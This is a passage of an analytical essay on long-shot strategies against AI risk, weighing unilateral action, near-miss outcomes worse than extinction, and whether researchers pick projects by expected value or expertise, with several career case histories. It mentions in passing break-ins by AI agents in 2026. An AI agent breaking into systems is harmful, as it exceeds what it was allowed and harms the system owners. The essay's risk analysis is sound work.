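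*HIA and X-risk part 2* explains why the first of these arguments is the weakest. Laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in either direction could weaken society's control over dangerous research. The claim that brilliant people would see the danger is easier to test. One commenter pointed out that millions of people already have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on AI risk. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking this through but expected to conclude that enhancement was very valuable anyway, as was finding ways to influence other traits.

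His *FAQ* adds that a credible plan to cure diseases with human talent might weaken the public case for AGI. He presumes the effect would not be very large, because many developers want money or power.

### A proof that makes people less careful

A proof based on a poor model of the world would be harmful if it persuaded people to release a system they would otherwise have withheld. Suppose an AI system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if a company releases it. Without a guarantee, there is a 20% chance that officials will allow the release, so the overall risk is 1%. The company then verifies the system against a model that leaves out something important. This removes some real faults and cuts the chance of disaster after release to 2%, but it also raises the chance of approval to 90%, so the overall risk rises to 1.8%.

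The proof would have to cut the chance of disaster below 1.1% to avoid adding to the risk. Nobody could confirm this from the proof itself, because its model leaves out the relevant danger.

A defender of provable safety can answer that officials who hold back 80% of dangerous systems don't exist. Companies already release powerful AI without any guarantee, and if this system would have been released anyway, verification cut the risk from 5% to 2%. This is a good answer today. It gets weaker if governments become more cautious, as advocates of gatekeepers want, because a certificate would then have more influence on their decisions. Approvals that expire and monitors that check the model's assumptions would limit the damage, but only from errors that show up before a disaster.

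### Secrecy and its limits

A new method for building AI safely may also advance AI development in general. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, came largely from people working on safety, and it helped turn language models into products that millions of people use.

Conjecture tried to avoid this with an "infohazard" policy for information that could do harm if it spread. Before publishing its announcement of cognitive emulation, the company had it checked under this policy, with comments from outside reviewers, and left out most of the technical details.

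Having outside reviewers partly addresses the complaint that nobody could examine the project, but they can't replace a large field of critics. The critic of emulation research says safety work in general faces a dilemma, because researchers who publish what they learn about powerful AI help the companies building it, while those who keep it to themselves are too few and too isolated to solve such a hard problem.

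Secrets also leak. Only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, when staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism and published it. The staff thought nuclear secrecy was keeping the public out of important decisions. Bostrom and colleagues use this as an example of the unilateralist's curse, because the staff could publish on their own even though all four governments had chosen to keep the secret.

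Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively prefer open science and free software for emulation research, as long as people can secure the computers that run emulations. They accept that openness may be more dangerous if those computers are bound to be insecure. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are evidence against the assumption that people can secure them.

### Lost money and lost trust

Yudkowsky warns that someone who invents a desperate scheme and answers every objection with "we're all doomed otherwise" has stopped checking whether the scheme works, and may not notice that it does harm. Such a scheme also takes money and talent from projects that could benefit from a lucky development. If its supporters panic in public or lie to keep people calm, officials have less reason to listen to anyone else who warns of the same danger.

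In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish wrote that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work. One reader replied that causing enormous damage is much easier than solving alignment, so an appeal for bold plans could do net harm even if it misled only a few people. Ladish agreed that this was a legitimate concern, but thought people drawn to destructive plans tended to be bad at carrying them out. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example is only slightly reassuring, because the cult still killed people.

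Ordinary long shots can reduce trust even when nobody behaves badly. If a group promises an emulated fly and delivers much less, the next group will have a harder time raising money. This damage is limited, and a project can avoid most of it by reporting its failures honestly. One reader also expected that a hundred people, each pursuing their own idea of a winning move without shared leadership, would get in one another's way.

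### Outcomes worse than extinction

Brian Tomasik, who helped found a research institute devoted to preventing suffering, argues that a nearly aligned AI could be worse than one indifferent to people, even if the indifferent AI killed everyone. The indifferent AI would then have little reason to keep conscious beings around, whereas an AI that shared most human values would aim for a world full of them. If its makers had taught it to keep people alive but left out the importance of relieving pain, it might keep enormous numbers of people alive in misery.

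Benson-Tilsen thinks that most possible arrangements of conscious matter probably involve suffering and that only a small fraction are good, which supports this fear.

Under a threshold payoff, a near miss is worth the same as a distant one, but if Tomasik is right, a near miss is worse. Suppose any result up to one unit below the required level leads to a world as bad as survival is good. The steady plan, which falls three units short on average, then has a 2.1% chance of a near miss and a 0.13% chance of survival. The riskier plan, which falls four units short on average with twice the spread, has a 4.4% chance of a near miss and a 2.3% chance of survival. Both plans are slightly worse than having no plan, and the riskier one no longer has an advantage over the steady one.

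People who give special weight to preventing suffering, as Tomasik does, would judge both plans more harshly. If the bad world were ten times as bad as survival is good, a project that raised the chance of survival by 2 percentage points and the chance of a near miss by more than 0.2 percentage points would be harmful on balance.

The risk of a near miss is higher for some long shots than for others. An AI built with half-understood copies of human drives could plausibly be a near miss, as could a conscious but damaged emulation, which might suffer at a thousand times human speed. The risk is lower for human enhancement, because a failed attempt would leave AI as indifferent to people as before. It is also lower for a grid controller with no concept of human welfare, which is very unlikely to acquire a slightly wrong one.

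Tomasik's argument is hard to weigh because nobody knows how common terrible near misses would be. Small errors in an AI's values might usually lead to a dull or unfair world that people would still prefer to extinction. An AI that shared most human values might also want its mistakes corrected. But the argument still holds if terrible near misses are unlikely, provided their expected harm outweighs the value of a chance of survival that pessimists themselves consider tiny.

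### The years a bet can cost

Even if AGI is already certain to kill everyone, a failed bet that makes it arrive sooner shortens people's lives. Suppose a project has a 0.5% chance of securing survival and a 20% chance of bringing AGI forward by two years. If survival would give the average person another 40 years of life, the project adds 0.2 years per person on average and takes away 0.4. For people alive today, it breaks even only if survival would give them an average of 80 more years each.

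The answer changes for people who count future generations, because the project's 0.5% chance of success would then benefit everyone who might ever live. They should still count the lost time, since other projects could have used it. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and another plan will be ready in 40 years with a 20% chance of working. Losing two years would lower that plan's chance of succeeding before AGI arrives by about 0.25 percentage points. A 20% chance of losing those years lowers it by 0.05 points on average, which is a tenth of the project's expected gain.

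On the other side, Bostrom noted that people who care only about those alive today have a reason to want faster progress, because advanced technology might save some of them from dying of old age or disease. Pessimists can't use this argument, because it assumes the technology probably won't kill those people first.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest remedy for the unilateralist's curse is for people to share their evidence, since they may then find that they agree. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that this takes time and that sharing the evidence may itself be dangerous.

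People who can't consult one another can require a higher estimated value before acting alone. In one version of the model, someone who alone can act should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. If two people could act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and if four could, above 1. A lone pessimist who finds the illustrative project barely worthwhile should therefore not pursue it. The drawback is that sometimes nobody will pursue a good project.

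A vote would have stopped the two most pessimistic MIRI researchers in the earlier example. But it is hard to decide who should vote. If only people able to carry out an emulation project could vote, the vote would exclude everyone who had stayed out of the field because they thought it was dangerous.

In mid-1974, American microbiologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines. After two later studies that some people thought could help someone make biological weapons, a group of journals began screening papers and asking for outside advice. Neither arrangement had legal force, so both depended on nearly everyone cooperating.

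Another option is to work in stages, starting small and continuing only if the results look safe. This suits enhancement, where parents and doctors could start with modest changes, and provable safety, where engineers could start with systems that can't do much damage. It works poorly for emulation, because the middle stages produce the partial knowledge that emulation's critics fear most. A project could start with the parts of the brain that supply built-in drives, as Byrnes recommends for mapping, but that would delay a working emulation.

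Outside review takes time, and the most pessimistic people have the least reason to wait. Suppose a review delays the illustrative project by a year, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in that year. The delay cuts the project's chance of success from 0.5% to 0.45%. For someone who puts the chance of survival at 30%, the delay is worthwhile if the review lowers the chance of harm from 20% to 19.8%. For someone who puts the chance of survival at 1%, the review has to lower the chance of harm to about 10%. The people most willing to start a dangerous project would therefore often refuse a review that others thought obviously worthwhile. A funder who wanted a review would have to make it a condition of the grant.

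## Whether people choose by expected value or by expertise

A funder who can't check a long shot's odds has to rely partly on the judgement of the people proposing it. It would help to know whether they chose the project because it offers the best chance of survival or because it suits what they already know and enjoy. These reasons are hard to separate because a project's expected value depends on the skills of the people doing it.

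### When expertise should decide

Suppose a unit of progress on bet A is worth three times as much as a unit on bet B, but a particular researcher would make five times as much progress on B. In a year, this person could produce 3 units of value on A or 5 on B, so they should choose B.

The answer can change if the researcher has time to learn. Suppose that after three years of work on A, they would progress as fast there as on B. They would produce 3 units of value a year for the first three years and 15 a year after that.

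| Years of work left | Value from staying with B | Value from switching to A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 25 | 39 |
| 10 | 50 | 114 |

Switching to unfamiliar work is better for anyone with more than about 3.6 years left before AGI. Someone who expects AGI in two or three years therefore has a good reason to stay with familiar work. People who back human enhancement or brain emulation are counting on having decades, so they have less reason to choose work based on their present skills.

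Studies have found different effects of changing field on scientists' careers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examines people who applied for a PhD outside their previous discipline. Universities were less willing to admit them, and those who enrolled were less likely to graduate. They were also no more likely to produce exceptionally influential work, which weakens the case for a pessimist to change field and accept a worse average result for a better chance of an extraordinary one. Yu (2021), in *Become a better you*, found that among more than 14,000 physics authors, those who changed direction most also tended to gain most in scientific impact. Some of them may have changed direction because their earlier work had gone badly, in which case their results would probably have improved anyway.

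*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) distinguishes two disadvantages of changing topic. Scientists find it harder to produce valuable ideas outside their own field, and new audiences may be slow to recognise their work. Someone trying to maximise humanity's chance of survival should give full weight to the first disadvantage, but consider the second only to the extent that recognition brings money, colleagues or influence.

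### How to tell the explanations apart

A match between a person's training and their bet is weak evidence of bias. Suppose people who choose by expected value end up in a project that matches their training 80% of the time, and people who follow their preferences do so 95% of the time. If both kinds of people are equally common, a match raises the chance that someone followed their preferences from 50% to only 54%, while a mismatch raises the chance that they chose by expected value from 50% to 80%. Changing fields is therefore much stronger evidence of how someone chose than staying in one.

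It is easier to tell whether someone chose a project by expected value if they wrote down the odds beforehand, because they can't later adjust those odds to fit the choice. Agreement among people with different training is also useful evidence, because a biologist and a logician who favour the same project can't both be following their training. A person who drops a project when the evidence turns against it probably wasn't doing it only because they enjoyed the work.

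Each of these tests can mislead. People leave fields because they are bored or out of money, and odds written in advance may already reflect a preference. People with different degrees may have read the same essays.

### People who changed their bet

Before directing ARIA's work on mathematical guarantees, Dalrymple led Nemaload, a project to emulate the roundworm's nervous system. He planned to use light to activate individual neurons in living worms thousands of times and record how the other neurons responded. In 2011 he expected to finish within two or three years, and wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* reports that he abandoned the project in 2012 and that the problem was still open in 2025.

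Dalrymple made a prediction that other people could check, and later admitted he had been overconfident. But he stopped working on emulation for lack of funding, not because the evidence had turned against it. By his own account, the project needed about $1 million, he had raised roughly a tenth of that, and his main backer lost interest. He also worked as a software engineer at Twitter and co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin. That background may have made proofs about software attractive to him, but it also gave him relevant skills, so his change of field does little to show whether he chose by expected value or by expertise.

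Benson-Tilsen moved much further from his training. According to Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, he has a degree in mathematics, began a doctorate in logic and joined MIRI in June 2017 to work on the theory of rational decision-making. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026) reports that after seven years he concluded that he wasn't smart enough to solve alignment, and that he doesn't think anyone alive is. He then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to promote reprogenetics, according to Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025). In his *FAQ*, he wishes he had started a decade earlier instead of "bashing my head against the AGI alignment problem".

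Money probably doesn't explain his choice. In *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, an online appeal for funding, Benson-Tilsen reported that he had no other funding and was living on his savings. He published his model of a head start in 2022, apparently about two years before he left MIRI, but it covers only part of what he needed to compare the two careers.

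However, MIRI's leaders already thought well of human enhancement, so he moved to a bet that people around him respected. His main reason was that alignment needs better thinkers more than money, and that view also came from his years of working on alignment. His expertise may therefore have influenced the choice by giving him a reason to leave.

AE Studio gave up one long shot for others. Its founder, Judd Rosenblatt, built a consulting business to pay for more ambitious projects, starting with brain–computer interfaces. He hoped these might eventually make people smart enough to solve alignment. AE Studio says that as OpenAI released increasingly strong models, the company came to expect AGI too soon for the interfaces to help. In *Biologically Inspired AI Alignment*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Rosenblatt says the interface work had gone better and faster than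 the company expected. People who leave a project while it is going well, because they think it will finish too late, are choosing by expected value.

The company's next choices were closer to its background. Two of its first alignment projects were inspired by the brain. One trained AI systems to model their own internal states, and another reduced the difference between how a system represents itself and how it represents others. The company may have preferred familiar ideas, or it may have been making sensible use of skills that few alignment researchers had.

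The history also shows why dated records are better than recollections. AE Studio says it turned to neglected ideas in 2022, but the podcast's host presents the company's 2024 survey of alignment researchers as a reason for the turn. The 2022 date is also uncertain, because the company lists the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 among its reasons. Accounts like this can become tidier over time without anyone being dishonest.

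MIRI turned to policy even though its staff's skills were in technical research. One reader of MIRI's strategy update welcomed the change, but wondered whether people hired for technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could do outreach. If they were much worse at outreach than at research, MIRI would have to value progress in policy far more than progress in research for the move to make sense.

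These few histories show that some people give up the work they were trained for, but not how common this is. They are public because the people involved chose to explain themselves, and anyone who has changed careers has a reason to describe the change as well considered. People who stayed in their fields without comparing the alternatives seldom publish anything about it.

### Three routes to one problem

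Wentworth claims that people with very different starting points have reached the same problem. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he says that he, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, were all working on roughly the same question: what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. He calls this "convergent evolution". He came to the question through biology and economics, where he had already met what he considers the same obstacles. He argues that most people start by asking how to align an AI and need years to discover what makes it difficult.

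If he is right, this is better evidence than any single career. But Wentworth admits that he didn't develop his views independently. He had read Yudkowsky's essays at university, followed MIRI's work for years and attended its summer programme in 2019. He says, however, that many others, including some MIRI employees, had as much contact with MIRI without coming to agree with it.

Wentworth also picked his examples after the fact. Suppose there were 100 equally attractive problems and each researcher chose one at random. Among 125 researchers, we would expect about 32 groups of three to share a problem by chance. Among 20 researchers, we would expect only about 0.1, so finding one would be surprising. The strength of his evidence therefore depends on how many people he would have counted as examples if they had agreed.

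He says that people's views become more alike the longer they stay in the field. This could happen because they learn what the hard problems are, because people who disagree leave, or because those who stay keep reading one another's work. Even real agreement on a problem doesn't guarantee progress. One researcher who studied Wentworth's work credited him with good intuitions and a plan for the whole problem, but found his technical ideas underwhelming on close inspection.

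Surveys can also exaggerate agreement. A reader of *Survey of AI safety*, which reports a poll of people prominent in the field, objected that the organisers had invited many of the participants partly because they shared certain views. The organisers had then given participants influential memos to read before asking for their opinions. The reader estimated that the group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

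### What alignment researchers studied

In 2022, two people with backgrounds in cognitive science and neuroscience looked up the latest degree of each author on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. They reported in *Brain enthusiasts in AI safety* that nearly all the degrees were in computer science, physics or mathematics. Their two possible explanations are that alignment needs those skills, or that the first people in the field attracted others like themselves.

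The two writers admit a bias towards their own subjects. They also warn about the "law of the instrument", the tendency to apply a familiar tool to every problem. But they point out that a specialist may be the only person present who knows a relevant fact. For example, if nobody has mentioned the mating habits of meerkats, an expert on meerkats should at least consider whether those habits matter.

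Their count records people's degrees but doesn't compare them with the approaches those people favour, so it can't show whether training determines the choice of bet. A degree is also only a rough measure of what someone knows. One researcher with a computer science degree replied that they had worked in a cognitive science laboratory, and the writers offered to change the entry. Byrnes, who works on the brain's built-in drives, has no PhD in neuroscience.

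No published survey appears to make the missing comparison, though AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* comes closest. Only about 40% of the alignment researchers who answered had been in the field for two years or more, so long attachment to a method can't explain most of their preferences. They were also good at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising, which could mean that they follow the crowd or that they have looked carefully at the field.

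### Research taste

Researchers often attribute their choices to taste, which *IdeaTaste* (2026) defines as the judgement of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. Such judgement can be real knowledge that a researcher can't put into numbers, like a chess player's intuition about moves.

Some research taste rests on reasons that others can examine and dispute, not just on a liking for a certain kind of mathematics. Wentworth would be happy with less than an AI that learns human values in full, but he aims for that because he thinks an easier target makes it too easy for researchers to fool themselves. He gives corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, as an example of an easier target.

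*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts in natural language processing could tell which of two research ideas had performed better in published experiments. Five experts with relevant backgrounds judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. With so few pairs, their true accuracy could be as high as about 63%.

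The experts didn't share a strong sense of which ideas were good, either. Individuals agreed with the majority of their panel 75% of the time, but members of a five-person panel would do so about 69% of the time if they chose by tossing coins. The experts often favored mathematically complicated ideas that didn't work. A language model trained on the results of earlier papers chose correctly for 64% of the same pairs, which suggests that the descriptions contained useful clues that the experts missed.

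Choosing between two similar methods in about nine minutes is very different from choosing a problem to spend ten years on. Experts may be better at avoiding hopeless projects than at ranking two publishable ones. But the comparison is also too generous to people who back long shots. Researchers in language processing find out within months whether their ideas worked, and chess players find out within hours. No enhanced or emulated researcher has yet solved alignment, so people who favour projects to create such researchers have had little chance to correct their judgment.

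*IdeaTaste* gives some support for trusting a field's shared judgement. It compares over 90,000 research proposals by AI systems with what human researchers went on to publish. When experts reviewed a sample without knowing who had written what, the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. Ideas may therefore usually be neglected because they are weak. However, the reviewers came from the same research culture as the papers and might have undervalued a good idea for the same reasons as the rest of their field.

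Machine learning researchers have misjudged an unpopular approach before. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025), most of them considered deep neural networks impractical and inelegant until 2012, when one called AlexNet did far better than expected at recognising images. The study followed more than 5,000 scientists through the change and found that those who were already successful or belonged to established teams adapted more slowly. After 2012, scientists who stayed closer to their earlier work tended to publish more papers but have less influence.

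Most of these scientists changed direction only moderately, although those who changed more had greater influence on average. Bao and colleagues suggest that larger changes would have reduced their output and that institutions discouraged such changes. This is some evidence that scientists across a whole field can stay too close to what they know. But the study covers only one revolution, which succeeded, and scientists who abandon their expertise for an idea that fails would do much worse.

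### Motivation and visible progress

Enjoyment should count in the estimate of how much progress a researcher would make, since they might work hard on B for ten years but give up A after one. It should not count again in the estimate of how important that progress would be. In the opening example, someone who counted it twice might rate the two bets as equally important and think that B was five times better for them, when it was only two thirds better.

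Status can pull people towards unusual projects as well as away from them. AE Studio's account of its history uses Yudkowsky's verdict that its work was "not obviously stupid" as the heading for 2023. The company is partly joking, but a small community of pessimists has its own opinions about which projects deserve respect, and a newcomer may care about those opinions as much as an academic cares about publishing in a good journal.

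Dalrymple has said that the need for visible progress kept people away from his worm project after he left. He says an ambitious young scientist looks for work that needs an advance in only one speciality, produces publishable results along the way and has some connection to a major disease. Emulating a worm needed advances in at least six areas, and there would be little to publish until they all worked together. A recording of half the neurons, for example, might show only that the worm was looking for food, which anyone could see by watching it. The worm's nervous system also has little to do with human disease.

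According to Dalrymple, hardly anyone worked towards the goal between 2014 and 2017. Once or twice, a summer student in the laboratory best suited to the work spent a month looking into it, which Dalrymple guessed was 3% to 8% of the worldwide effort. He wasn't involved by then and admits that the causes are hard to separate. But in his account, other scientists could have neglected the project without misjudging its value, because they worked in a system that rewarded something else, like the losing coach who keeps calling short passes.

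The same pull can operate within a single long-shot bet. A team can count the neurons it has mapped or the theorems its software has proved, but it can't similarly measure whether a copied person would keep their character or whether a specification has left out a kind of harm. People who chose a bet for its expected value may still drift towards the parts where they can see progress.
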